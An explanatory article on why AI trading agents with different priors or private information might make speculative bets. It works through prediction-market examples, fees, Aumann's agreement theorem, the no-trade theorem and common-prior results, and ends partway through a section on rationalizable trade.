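# Betting between AI agents that hold different priors

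## What is a speculative bet, and why might two AI agents make one?

A speculative bet is a trade that two parties make only because they assign different probabilities to the same event. The bet moves money from the loser to the winner and creates none, yet both parties can expect to profit when they make it. Economists developed most of the theory with human investors in mind. It is now also relevant to AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a large language model, that take actions as well as answer questions. These agents have begun to place orders in financial markets for people. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, and the money at stake is the principal's.

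### How both sides can expect to win

Suppose two agents, A and B, disagree about how likely the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is to cut interest rates at its next meeting. A gives a cut a probability of 0.7, and B gives it 0.4. An agent's belief here means the probability it acts on, whatever its internal workings. A contract pays $1 if the cut happens and nothing if it doesn't. Markets in such contracts are called prediction markets.

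The contract's expected value to an agent is the sum of each possible payment multiplied by the agent's probability for it. For A, this is 0.7 × $1 + 0.3 × $0, or 70 cents; for B, it is 40 cents. If A buys the contract from B for 55 cents, each expects to gain 15 cents, because A pays 55 cents for something it values at 70, and B receives 55 cents for a promise it expects to cost 40.

| | If the cut happens | If it doesn't | Expected gain, by the agent's own probability |
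|---|---|---|---|
| A, who buys at $0.55 | +$0.45 | −$0.55 | +$0.15 |
| B, who sells at $0.55 | −$0.45 | +$0.55 | +$0.15 |
| A and B together | $0 | $0 | +$0.30 |

The 30 cents in the corner of the table appear only because A and B calculated with different probabilities, and the bet doesn't produce this money. If both expected gains are calculated with the same probability p of a cut, A's is p − 0.55 and B's is 0.55 − p, which add up to zero. An onlooker with its own probability for the cut will therefore conclude that at most one of the two has made a good bet, though two onlookers may disagree about which.

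At any price between 40 and 70 cents, both agents expect to gain. The price changes how these imagined gains are divided but not their total, which is always 30 cents, the gap between the probabilities.

A real exchange works slightly differently but produces the same result. Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets, matches a user who wants "Yes" with a user who wants "No". Both put up money in advance, and the holder of the correct contract receives all of it, according to the company's description in Business Wire's *Kalshi partners with Solidus Labs to power next generation trade surveillance* (2026). In the example, A would put in 55 cents and B 45 cents, and the winner would receive the dollar.

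Fees turn this zero-sum bet into a certain loss for the pair, equal to whatever they pay in fees. In a fee schedule filed with the US futures regulator, Kalshi set the charge for a trade at 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent, where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. For 100 contracts at 55 cents, that comes to $1.74. The filing is some years old, but InGame (2026), a guide to the fees of American prediction markets, found that in late August 2026 Kalshi's charge still varied with the price and was higher in the middle of the range, while the brokerage Robinhood charged a flat 2 cents a contract. Neither charge would deter A and B, because each expects to make $15 on 100 contracts and would pay only a dollar or two in fees. They would still bet if their combined fees were just under $30, the total gain they imagine.

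### Needs, risks and beliefs

Unlike a speculative bet, most trade happens because people need different things, and an agent can make this kind of trade for them too. Robinhood (2026) gives the example of a collector who tells an agent to buy a new sneaker in the right size whenever the price drops below $300. The sale leaves both the collector and the shop better off because the collector values the shoes more than the shop does, even if they agree about every fact.

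Risk sharing is harder to tell apart from speculation because it can use the same contract. Suppose a company will earn $100,000 this quarter if the Federal Reserve cuts rates and only $40,000 if it doesn't, and that the company and a large trading firm agree the chance of a cut is one half. The company buys 60,000 contracts that pay $1 each if there is no cut, at 52 cents apiece, for $31,200. If the Fed cuts rates, the company keeps $100,000 − $31,200 = $68,800. If it doesn't, the company has $40,000 − $31,200 + $60,000, which is also $68,800. Without the contracts it would have averaged $70,000, so it gives up $1,200 on average in return for certainty. The trading firm expects to earn that $1,200, and because it holds many unrelated positions, this one adds little to its overall risk. This trade also sums to zero in money. The gain comes from moving the risk to a party better able to bear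 it, and both sides can see that gain while holding the same belief about the chance of a cut.

One way to test whether a trade is speculative is to ask whether any price would still suit both parties if they agreed on the event's probability. The company and the trading firm could still find such a price, but A and B would have no reason to trade. Many real trades mix hedging and speculation. A company may buy more contracts than its hedge requires because it also thinks the market has the odds wrong.

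The test is difficult to apply from outside. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) describes how Fathom Energy, an environmental hedge fund in Houston, used a Kalshi contract tied to California's auction of carbon allowances as a hedge in April 2026. The broker who arranged it told Chernikova that every trade his firm had brokered on the exchange was a genuine hedge, but nobody can check this without knowing what else the clients own, and the firm generally doesn't know. Institutions traded $26.3 billion on Kalshi that October, and it is unclear how much of that was hedging. The mix of contracts gives a rough hint. In the month before 20 November, sports contracts and combination bets made up about 85% of all volume on the platform, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%. Some people do have income that depends on a football result,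 but it is hard to believe that they account for most of that volume.

### Private information and different priors

Why would A say 0.7 and B 0.4 in the first place? There are two possible answers, and the theory treats them very differently.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before receiving the information at issue. When the information arrives, the agent updates, or revises those probabilities by Bayes's rule. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't.

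Both agents start with a probability of 0.5 for a cut, or odds of 1. A sees a weak inflation figure of the kind that precedes 70% of cuts and 30% of meetings without one. The likelihood ratio is 7/3, so A's odds become 7/3 and its probability 0.7. B sees a stern speech by a central banker, of the kind that precedes 40% of cuts and 60% of meetings without one, so its odds become 2/3 and its probability 0.4. They disagree only because of private information, which is evidence that one agent has and another lacks. They have a common prior, a single probability distribution from which both of their beliefs follow by updating. If they shared their evidence, each would multiply the starting odds of 1 by 7/3 and by 2/3, assuming that the figure and the speech are independent given the outcome. Both would then have odds of 14/9, or a probability of about 0.61, and no disagreement left to bet on.

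In the other case, A starts at 0.7 and B at 0.4, before either has seen any evidence. Both then see the inflation figure and the speech, and A moves to about 0.78 and B to about 0.51. They still disagree, even though they have the same evidence and have both updated correctly, and A's odds are still three and a half times B's. These agents have different priors, which economists call heterogeneous priors. A prior in the full sense also covers what evidence an agent expects under each outcome, so two agents that start at 0.5 but read the same speech as pointing in opposite directions also have different priors.

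The distinction matters because an offer to bet can reveal private information. If B's belief rests on such information, B's willingness to sell at 55 cents is evidence that B has discouraging news, so A should lower its own probability. B, seeing that A is keen to buy, should likewise raise its own. In the example, if each can infer exactly how strong the other's evidence is, both arrive at 0.61 without discussing inflation or speeches, and they no longer have a reason to bet. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes a laboratory version of this situation, in which three AI agents traded a contract that paid 0 or 1. Each agent held private signals, and the signals together determined the payoff. To trade well, an agent had to reason about what the others knew, and about what they knew of its own knowledge.

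A fact is common knowledge between A and B if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If a report reaches each of them separately, both know what it says, but it may not be common knowledge until it is read aloud in a room where they can plainly see each other. Economists' no-trade theorems show that if two agents have a common prior, and some further conditions hold, it can't be common knowledge between them that both expect to gain from a purely speculative bet.

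With different priors, that obstacle to betting is gone. A learns nothing new from B's offer if A already knows that B starts from 0.4. The two can share all their evidence and their priors, make everything common knowledge, and still agree to bet. More honesty or more careful reasoning wouldn't prevent this bet, though it would prevent one that arose because an agent failed to ask what the other side knew. In practice, an agent often can't tell whether the other side has a different prior or better information. An agent that attributes every offer to an odd prior will sooner or later bet against someone who knows more, which can be expensive.

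### Agents that already trade for people

AI agents can already trade for their owners. On 27 May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to dedicated brokerage accounts, at first only to trade shares. Robinhood suggests using the agents both to manage risk and to act on a belief. For example, an agent can look for holdings that are too concentrated and rebalance them, or build a portfolio for an investor "with conviction in AI or semiconductors". According to Robinhood (2026), customers had opened more than 150,000 of these accounts by late September, when the company was adding its own agents to the app.

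On 23 September 2026, the investing app Public announced AI agents that can trade contracts on the prediction market Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). A customer describes a strategy, the agent turns it into fixed rules, and once the customer approves them, the agent can trade only within those rules. The product is meant for events such as interest-rate decisions, so two of Public's customers could set up something close to A and B's bet today. The cryptocurrency exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit have also introduced agent trading, as Ang (2026) noted in October in *Who's trading your crypto?*.

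How much the agents trade is less certain. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood itself says that agents *use its tools* that often, and those tools include market data, so many of the 30 million may be look-ups. In the summer, a Robinhood executive told The Information that customers were mostly experimenting, some by pitting one agent against another to compare results. Such a contest isn't a bet between the agents, because Robinhood sends its customers' orders to trading firms and exchanges. One agent's order may be matched with another's there, but neither agent would normally know.

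Agents could still disagree, because Robinhood's customers can choose among several models from OpenAI and Anthropic and subscribe to data services at $5 to $30 a month, covering, for example, options activity, weather forecasts and trades by members of Congress. An agent with a subscription has information that an agent without one lacks. Two models might also disagree when given the same data, as agents with different priors do, but the fact that they are different models doesn't show that they would.

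### Exploitation, churn and waste

When A and B bet once, with money that their principals can spare, little harm follows. Three things could make it worse.

Exploitation is systematic gain by one agent, or by an outsider, from another agent's mistaken or differing beliefs. Suppose a third agent buys the contract from B at 45 cents and sells it to A at 65. A and B each still expect to gain 5 cents, and the third agent gains 20 cents whatever the Federal Reserve does. It can do this without an opinion about interest rates, as long as it knows that A and B disagree. Something related already happens among people. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College, told Chernikova that one group of institutions on prediction markets trades against small traders' biases, such as their habit of paying too much for longshots.

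Churn is repeated trading that changes who holds an asset without putting it to better use. If A and B take turns being the more optimistic agent from day to day, the contract can pass back and forth all week. Human traders eventually get tired or go to sleep, but Robinhood has announced a feature, Loops, that would let an agent run a strategy continuously overnight.

The last harm is wasted resources, including fees, computing time, data, and the effort spent outguessing the other side. If A's principal and B's principal each pay $10 a month for data to sharpen their bets against each other, together they are $20 a month poorer before fees, and the pot they are competing for hasn't grown. Others may benefit, since the bets produce a price that carries information. The asset manager Franklin Templeton, for example, takes no positions in prediction markets but uses their data in forming its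 investment views.

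## Why do agents that share a prior refuse to bet with each other?

When A and B in the interest-rate example disagreed only because of private information, each could work out the other's evidence from the offer to trade, and the bet disappeared once both reached 0.61. This was easy because a single number was enough to infer everything the other side had seen. Economists have proved that the bet also disappears when offers reveal much less. Their argument starts from a four-page article about opinions that doesn't discuss trading.

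### Aumann's agreement theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) models knowledge with a set of possible states of the world. Each state specifies every relevant fact, including what each agent learns, and exactly one state is true. An agent's information is a partition of the states into cells that don't overlap. The agent learns which cell contains the true state but can't tell the states within that cell apart.

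Aumann's example has four equally likely states, 1 to 4, and an event E that happens in states 1 and 4. Agent A can tell only whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and agent B can tell only whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4}. These sets are called cells. If the true state is 1, A knows only that it is 1 or 2 and gives E a probability of 1/2, while B knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3 and gives E a probability of 1/3. These are the agents' posteriors, meaning their probabilities after learning their cells. With a prior p and a cell C, the posterior of E is p(E ∩ C) / p(C), the share of the cell's probability that falls on states where E happens.

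In this example, each agent even knows the other's posterior for E. A knows that the state is 1 or 2, and B's posterior is 1/3 in both. B knows that A's posterior is 1/2 in every state. They still disagree because the posteriors aren't common knowledge. B can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 A couldn't rule out state 4, where B would be certain of E. So B has to allow for the possibility that A doesn't know whether B's posterior is 1/3 or 1.

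A fact is common knowledge if it holds in the true state, in every state that A can't distinguish from it, in every state that B can't distinguish from any of those, and so on until no new states appear. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, describes this process as "zigzagging" between the partitions. In the example, the zigzag runs from state 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, which covers every state. "B's posterior is 1/3" is false in state 4, so it isn't common knowledge.

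Aumann's theorem is that if two agents have a common prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors are equal. The proof is short:

1. Let M be the set of states the zigzag reaches. It consists of whole cells of A's partition, and also of whole cells of B's.
2. If it is common knowledge that A's posterior is a, then A's posterior is a in every one of A's cells C inside M. So p(E ∩ C) = a × p(C) for each of them.
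3. Adding these equations up gives p(E ∩ M) = a × p(M).
4. If B's posterior is b, the same steps give p(E ∩ M) = b × p(M). Therefore a = b.

The two agents may have completely different evidence, but a still equals b because both average over the same set M with the same prior p. If their priors differed, the two sums would contain different values of p, and a would not have to equal b.

Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because he thought it mathematically trivial once the framework was in place. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that as students in 1977 they couldn't believe Aumann's paper, and neither could their adviser, Kenneth Arrow.

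Aumann defended the assumption of a common prior with an argument from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that agents have no rational basis for different probabilities if they have always received exactly the same information. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily. This might count against Harsanyi's view, but they might also disagree because they suspect each other of systematic errors.

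### How an exchange of opinions produces agreement

The theorem covers only the final agreement, and *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes a process that leads to it. The agents take turns announcing their posteriors, without giving reasons, and each listener rules out the states in which the speaker would have announced something else. In Aumann's example, when the true state is 1, the exchange takes four steps.

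| Announcement | States in which the speaker would announce this | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A announces 1/2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Nothing |
| B announces 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 | The state isn't 4, where B would announce 1 |
| A repeats 1/2 | 1, 2 | The state isn't 3, where A would now announce 0 |
| B announces 1/2 | 1, 2 | Nothing further |

A announces 1/2 both times, but only the second announcement gives B new information. A would have begun with 1/2 in state 3 as well, because it couldn't have told state 3 from state 4. After B's announcement of 1/3 ruled out state 4, though, A would have known in state 3 that E was false, and would have announced 0. When A repeats 1/2 instead, B can rule out state 3, so it narrows {1,2,3} to {1,2} and moves to 1/2.

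A learned nothing new about the state from B's announcement of 1/3, since A already knew that the state wasn't 4. But the announcement made that fact common knowledge, and without it A's second announcement would have been as uninformative as the first.

This process always ends if there are finitely many states, because each announcement either splits one of the listener's cells or gives the listener no new information, and only finitely many splits are possible. When no announcement can split a cell, the posteriors are common knowledge and so, by Aumann's theorem, equal. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number n, two agents can repeat the same conflicting opinions n times and then suddenly agree.

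Each agent should expect the other's next figure to equal its own current one, on average. This differs from haggling, where each side gives ground until they meet in the middle. Just after announcing 1/3, B thinks there is a 2/3 chance that A will say 1/2 (states 1 and 2) and a 1/3 chance that A will say 0 (state 3). The average is 1/3, which is B's own opinion. Aaronson explains that this holds for all such conversations, because if B expected A's next figure to be higher than its own, B should already have raised its own.

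Agents can agree without having learned everything they could from each other. In an example from a review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum GreaterWrong, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and consider the chance that they rolled the same number. Both say 1/6, as they would have whatever they had rolled, so neither learns anything from the other's answer. If they told each other their rolls, they would know whether the rolls matched. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare in a precise sense, because they depend on exact coincidences between probabilities. If the dice are slightly uneven, so that each roll leads to a different posterior, announcing the posterior reveals the roll.

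An outsider can conclude little from reading such a conversation. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that almost any finite sequence of opinions could come from two rational agents with a common prior. The agents might both say 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4. The only exception is a sequence in which one agent announces 0 or 1, which amounts to claiming a proof, and the other does not agree at once. A log in which two AI agents disagree for ten rounds is therefore not proof that they have different priors.

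In *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) worked out which joint distributions of posteriors a group with a common prior can have, and expressed the answer as a "no-trade" condition. Part of the answer is that each agent's possible posteriors, averaged using the common prior, must equal the prior probability of the event, so the average is the same for every agent. This is harder to apply to real forecasts, because the observed frequencies may differ from the ones the prior implies.

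### The no-trade theorem

Trades are more complicated than opinions about one event. They can involve several parties, many possible payments and different attitudes to risk. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a theorem that covers all of this. Their traders start with some wealth, which may depend on facts such as the next interest-rate decision. Each then receives a private signal, which has no direct effect on anyone's wealth but may carry information about those facts. The theorem assumes that:

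- the starting allocation is efficient, meaning that before the signals arrive, no trade tied to the relevant facts could make one trader better off without making another worse off, judged by each trader's own beliefs;
- the traders have a common prior;
- no trader likes risk for its own sake;
- at the moment of trading, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that every trader finds it at least as good as not trading.

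Under these conditions, every trader must be indifferent between trading and not trading. If they are all strictly risk-averse, they don't trade.

The proof turns a trade made after the signals into a plan made before them. Suppose that a trade is common knowledge in the required sense and that one trader strictly gains from it. Let M again be the set of states that the zigzag reaches. Every trader finds the trade acceptable everywhere in M. Before the signals, the traders could have adopted the plan "make this trade if the true state lies in M, and otherwise do nothing". Since M consists of whole cells for each trader, the plan is at least as good as doing nothing in every cell, and for one trader it is better in some cell. All the traders would therefore have accepted the plan at the start, and one would have strictly gained, so the starting allocation wasn't efficient. This contradicts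 the first assumption.

The plan may depend on the signals as well as on the relevant facts. To handle this, Milgrom and Stokey replace each payment with its average given the facts. Traders who dislike risk and agree on how the signals relate to the facts are no worse off without the extra variation.

Once everyone has insured against the risks they care about, the only reason left to trade is the hope of winning someone else's money. For at least one trader, the other's willingness to accept is then a sign that the deal is worse than it looked. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's joke that he would refuse to join any club willing to admit him. The company that hedged against interest rates in the earlier example has less reason to worry, because its starting position wasn't efficient and the trading firm had a good reason to deal with it even without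 special information.

An agent may need several steps of reasoning to see the bad news. In an example bet from Milgrom and Stokey's paper, there are five possible signals and an event H that may or may not happen.

| Signal | Probability of this signal with H | Probability of this signal without H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

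A learns whether the signal is in {1,2}, {3,4} or {5}, and B learns whether it is in {1}, {2,3} or {4,5}. Under the proposed bet, B pays A $1 if H happens and A pays B $1 if it doesn't. Suppose the signal is 3. A knows only that it is 3 or 4, and gives H a probability of 0.20/0.30, or 2/3. B knows only that it is 2 or 3, and gives H a probability of 1/3. Each expects to win 33 cents on average, so naive agents bet.

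Slightly more careful agents bet too. A asks whether B's acceptance is informative. With signal 3, B would give H a 1/3 chance. With signal 4, B would see "4 or 5" and give H a 4/9 chance. B would accept either way, so A learns nothing from the acceptance and goes ahead. B reasons the same way about A.

The bet fails only if the agents start their reasoning from the extreme signals. On signal 1, B knows that H has a probability of 0.8 and refuses. If A sees "1 or 2" and B accepts, the signal must be 2, which gives H a probability of only 1/4, so A should refuse. By the same argument from the other end, A refuses on signal 5, and B therefore refuses on "4 or 5". A has seen "3 or 4" and knows that B would refuse on 4, so the bet can take effect only if the signal is 3. H then has a probability of 1/2, and the expected gain of 33 cents disappears. Risk-neutral agents would be indifferent, and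 the slightest risk aversion or the smallest fee would make them refuse.

Milgrom and Stokey's theorem requires only concordant beliefs, a weaker condition than a common prior: traders must agree on how likely each signal is given the relevant facts, but they may disagree about how likely the facts are. Two agents that start at 0.7 and 0.4 for a rate cut, but would interpret all news the same way, have concordant beliefs. The theorem allows them to bet at the start, because an allocation that is efficient by their own beliefs already includes that bet, but it rules out further bets when news arrives. Different starting probabilities can therefore explain one round of speculative betting, but under these assumptions, a new round after every news item would require the agents to disagree about what the news means.

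### Why a common prior is the exact condition

A common prior prevents bets. In finite models the converse is also true. If the agents have no common prior, there is a bet that every agent wants in every state. To see why, we work backwards from the agents' posteriors to the priors that could have produced them.

*Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) observed that the priors compatible with an agent's posteriors are the weighted averages of those posteriors. In Aumann's example, A's posteriors over the four states are (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), and B's are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). If A's posteriors get equal weights and B's get weights of 3/4 and 1/4, both averages are (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). No other weights make the two averages equal, so this is the only common prior.

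Now change one thing. When B learns {1,2,3}, let it give state 1 a probability of 1/2 and states 2 and 3 a probability of 1/4 each. A still considers states 1 and 2 equally likely, while B considers 1 twice as likely as 2, and neither agent can ever tell the two apart. A common prior can't have both ratios. It can't avoid the conflict by giving both states zero probability either, because B's ratios would then put everything on state 4, and A's would split it between 3 and 4. So these beliefs have no common prior, and there should be a bet that both agents want. One such bet is:

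| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A receives | −$4 | +$5 | +$2 | −$1 |
| B receives | +$4 | −$5 | −$2 | +$1 |

A expects to gain 50 cents whichever cell it learns. B expects to gain 25 cents if it learns {1,2,3} and $1 if it learns {4}. Both expect to profit in every state, so this is common knowledge, and neither will refuse the bet after reasoning further about the other's motives. With its original beliefs, B would have expected to lose $1 after learning {1,2,3}.

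With the new beliefs, both agents give E a probability of 1/2 in state 1. They could still bet on something else, so agreement on one question doesn't establish a common prior. A market that offered contracts only on E would give them nothing to bet on in state 1. The theorem guarantees that a suitable bet exists, but someone would still have to design it and be able to tell afterwards which state was true.

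Theorists call a bet agreeable if, in every state, the payments sum to zero and every agent expects a strict gain. In a finite model, an agreeable bet exists exactly when the agents have no common prior. Hellman and Pintér (2024) trace the history of this result in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*. Stephen Morris proved a version in his 1991 thesis and later published it in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris, 1994). Yossi Feinberg independently found an equivalent result, and Samet then showed that a single geometric fact underlies both results.

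That fact is the separating-hyperplane theorem. In two dimensions, it means that a straight line can separate any two closed, bounded shapes that have no dents and share no points. The sets of priors are shapes of this kind, in a space with one dimension per state, so if A's set and B's set have no point in common, some flat surface separates them. This means there is a list of payments g, one per state, and a constant c, such that the expected value of g is above c under all of A's priors and below c under all of B's. Subtracting c from every payment gives a new list, f, and lowers every expected value by exactly c, because probabilities sum to 1. The expected value of f is therefore positive for A and negative for B in every state, so both want a bet in which A receives f and B receives −f. Conversely, if A and B share a prior, no such bet exists, because the expected value of f under that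 prior would have to be both positive and negative.

Samet extended the argument to any number of agents. Among three agents, each pair can have a common prior even though the three together have none. The three then have an agreeable bet, although no two of them do.

The equivalence concerns the agents' present beliefs, even if they started from different priors. Hellman and Pintér (2024) give an example with five states, in which one agent starts from the prior (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/4, 1/4) and the other from 1/5 for each state. The first agent then learns whether the state is in {1,2,3} or {4,5}, and the second learns whether it is in {1,2} or {3,4,5}. Their posteriors are the same as if both had started from 1/5 for each state, so they have no agreeable bet. They could have bet on {1,2,3} before learning anything, since the first agent gave it a probability of 1/2 and the second gave it 3/5,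 but they no longer can because the first agent now knows whether the state is in that set.

*How Common Are Common Priors?*, by Hellman and Samet, keeps the agents' partitions fixed and varies their posteriors. Except for one special class of partitions, the posteriors that have a common prior form a "topologically small" set, so an arbitrarily small change can leave the agents without one. Taken literally, this would mean that almost any two agents could find a bet they would both accept.

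But the bets may not be worth much. Hellman and Pintér, in *Charges and Bets*, considered agents that insist on an expected gain of more than some fraction ε of the largest amount they could win or lose. Such a bet exists exactly when the agents' sets of priors still don't overlap after each has been widened by a distance ε. Agents whose priors nearly coincide can therefore find only bets whose expected gains are small relative to the stakes, and fees may easily cancel those gains. In the four-state bet above, B's smallest expected gain is 25 cents and its largest possible loss is $5, so a fee of 5% of that loss would remove B's reason to bet.

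### Infinite models

A program with finite memory can distinguish only finitely many situations, so the finite result is the natural one for AI agents. Economic models often allow infinitely many states. In those models, a common prior still rules out agreeable bets, but the absence of such bets no longer guarantees a common prior. Feinberg (2000), in *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors*, proved the converse under a compactness condition, which roughly makes an infinite model behave like a finite one, and gave an example showing that the condition is necessary.

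In Feinberg's example, the states are the positive integers. B can't tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, 5 from 6, and so on, and considers the two states in each pair equally likely. A recognises state 1 but can't tell 2 from 3, 4 from 5, and so on. A also considers the two states in most of its pairs equally likely, but in {2,3}, {6,7}, {14,15} and further pairs spaced ever farther apart, it considers the first state twice as likely as the second.

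A common prior would have to match all these ratios. If states 1 and 2 each have probability x, then states 3 to 6 each have x/2, states 7 to 14 each have x/4, and so on. Each block adds up to 2x, and there are infinitely many blocks, so the total can't be 1 and no common prior exists. But no agreeable bet exists either. Suppose A receives $1 in state 1. To satisfy B, A must then lose more than $1 in state 2, and to make up for that, A must receive more than $2 in state 3. The payment exceeds $4 by state 7 and $8 by state 15, and it keeps doubling, but the definition of a bet requires an upper limit on the payments.

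*Charges and Bets* restores the equivalence by also allowing priors that give zero probability to every finite set of states. Such priors obey the usual addition rule for finitely many events but not for infinitely many. In Feinberg's example, a prior of this kind is compatible with both agents' beliefs.

A common prior does not always rule out a weaker kind of bet, used by Morris and known as an acceptable bet, in which no agent expects a loss in any state and at least one expects a gain in some state. In finite models, there are no acceptable bets exactly when the agents have a common prior that gives every possible posterior of every agent a positive probability. In *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, Hellman and Pintér (2025) constructed two infinite models with the same single common prior and found an acceptable bet in only one of them. Knowing the common prior is therefore not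 always enough to tell whether the agents can bet, and Hellman and Pintér suggest speaking of the "consistency" of beliefs instead.

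## Which broken assumptions make betting possible?

Besides a common prior, the no-trade theorem assumes that agents assign an exact probability to everything that matters, can reason through any number of steps, and know that the other agents can do the same. Real agents may fall short in all of these ways, but that doesn't always make them bet more. For example, agents with imprecise probabilities often bet less.

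### Different priors

If A starts at 0.7 for a rate cut and B at 0.4, they have a bet to make before any news arrives. In his 1994 paper, Morris asked when agents like these will trade again as they receive private signals. He supposed that they had already made every trade on the relevant facts that they wanted, and worked out what they must agree on if there is to be no further trade. In plain terms, Morris's conditions are:

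| When the agents can trade | What they must agree on for no further trade |
|---|---|
| Before the signals arrive | How likely each combination of signals is, given the facts |
| When each has seen only its own signal | Roughly the same, except that an agent's view of how likely its own signal was no longer matters |
| When all the signals are public | How far each combination of signals shifts the odds |

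The last condition is easy to check with numbers. A's odds of a cut start at three and a half times B's. If both agents interpret a stern speech the same way, their existing bet still suits them. But if B multiplies its odds by 2/3 while A considers the speech uninformative, A stays at 0.7 and B falls to 0.31. A's odds are then more than five times B's, and both want to enlarge the bet.

Some disagreements never lead to a bet because nobody could settle the bet. Suppose A is about to run a forecasting tool that outputs "high" or "low". A gives "high" a probability of 0.7 and B gives it 0.4, so they could bet on the output if both could see it. If only A can see it, A, who would be betting on "high", will report "high" whatever the tool outputs, so B will refuse the bet. Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, recalls that his early work concentrated on such restrictions,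 and that the lesson he drew was that different priors do not always lead to trade. Whether agents trade also depends on which contracts are available. If agents can bet on the facts but not on one another's signals, a condition weaker than a common prior is enough to prevent trade, as Morris shows for a group in which one agent has no private information.

Agents may also want to hide their priors, since A will get a better price if B thinks A is barely interested. *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2007) studies two parties who don't know each other's priors and bet on what one of them will later do. Its main result shows how the cost of manipulating the outcome affects whether the parties can realise the gains they expect.

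Gagnon-Bartsch's *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* shows that when agents have both different priors and private information, the priors determine who buys, rather than who has good news. To see why, suppose that one of two agents will see a good or bad signal. Both agree that a good signal has a probability of 0.8 if the Federal Reserve is going to cut rates and 0.2 if it isn't. Each agent values the $1 contract at its probability of a cut.

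| | Before the signal | After a good signal | After a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability of a cut | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| B's probability of a cut | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

If only A sees the signal, A and B can trade at 80 cents. A will buy at that price only after a good signal, so B can infer that the signal was good. B then thinks the contract is worth 73 cents and will still sell it for 80. If only B sees the signal, they can trade at 25 cents. B will sell at that price only after a bad signal, so A can infer that the signal was bad. A then thinks the contract is worth 37 cents and will still buy it for 25.

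A is the buyer in both cases, and B would not buy from A at any price. If A has seen the signal and offers to sell at 50 cents, the signal must have been bad, and B should value the contract at only 14 cents. If B has seen it and offers to buy at 50 cents, the signal must have been good, and A should want at least 90 cents.

Gagnon-Bartsch's general result covers zero-sum trades with a wide choice of contracts. If trade in one direction produces a surplus, it can still do so after the traders swap their information. The traders would then never both accept a trade in the opposite direction, provided they take full advantage of their disagreements.

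A careless B might break this pattern. After a bad signal that only A has seen, A would be willing to sell at 39 cents, and B might buy because it started at 0.40 and didn't consider why A was selling. A failure to consider what the other side knows can explain that trade, while different priors can't. Gagnon-Bartsch makes the same point about such patterns in general. To test AI agents for this failure, one could swap two agents' data feeds and see whether the buyer and seller change places. If they do, at least one of them is probably ignoring the information in the other's offers.

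Agents may also have less to gain from betting as they learn more. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* shows that more information brings their beliefs closer to having a common prior, which lowers the limit on the gains that a bet can offer them all.

### Common knowledge of rationality

Gizatulina and Hellman (2019) argue in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors* that when rationality is common knowledge, speculative trade is impossible even between agents with different priors. They say a trade becomes acceptable to both sides only when at least one of them gives some probability, however slight, to the other being irrational. Most economists would say that A and B can bet at 55 cents even if their rationality is common knowledge, but Gizatulina and Hellman call this kind of view a misperception.

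This seems to contradict A and B's bet, which needs no private information and still happens when each knows the other's prior. If a rational agent is one that accepts a bet when it expects to gain by its own probabilities, A and B are both rational, both can know that they are, and both accept. Gizatulina and Hellman's theorem must therefore use a stricter definition of either a rational agent or trade.

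Harsanyi's view that rational agents with the same evidence must have the same probabilities is a stronger requirement that would produce both halves of the result. A could not then attribute B's 0.4 to a different prior. Either B has evidence that A lacks, or B is irrational. If A is certain that B is rational, A has to treat B's offer as evidence and won't bet, just as with a common prior. But if A allows even a one-in-a-thousand chance that B is irrational, A can attribute an offer that no rational agent would make to B's irrationality and bet with confidence.

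Under this requirement, the theorem and the example are consistent. They describe the same bet, and what most economists call a different prior counts as irrational. This classification may matter to someone deciding whether to correct an AI agent, but it doesn't change whether the agent will bet.

*Rationalizable Trade* (Morris and Skiadas, 2000) uses an explicit and more conventional definition and reaches a different answer. Two agents simultaneously decide whether to offer a trade, which happens only if both offer. An agent that expects no gain doesn't offer. Morris and Skiadas delete every strategy that isn't a best response to anything the other agent might do, then repeat this with the remaining strategies. They call a trade rationalizable if it survives every round of deletion.

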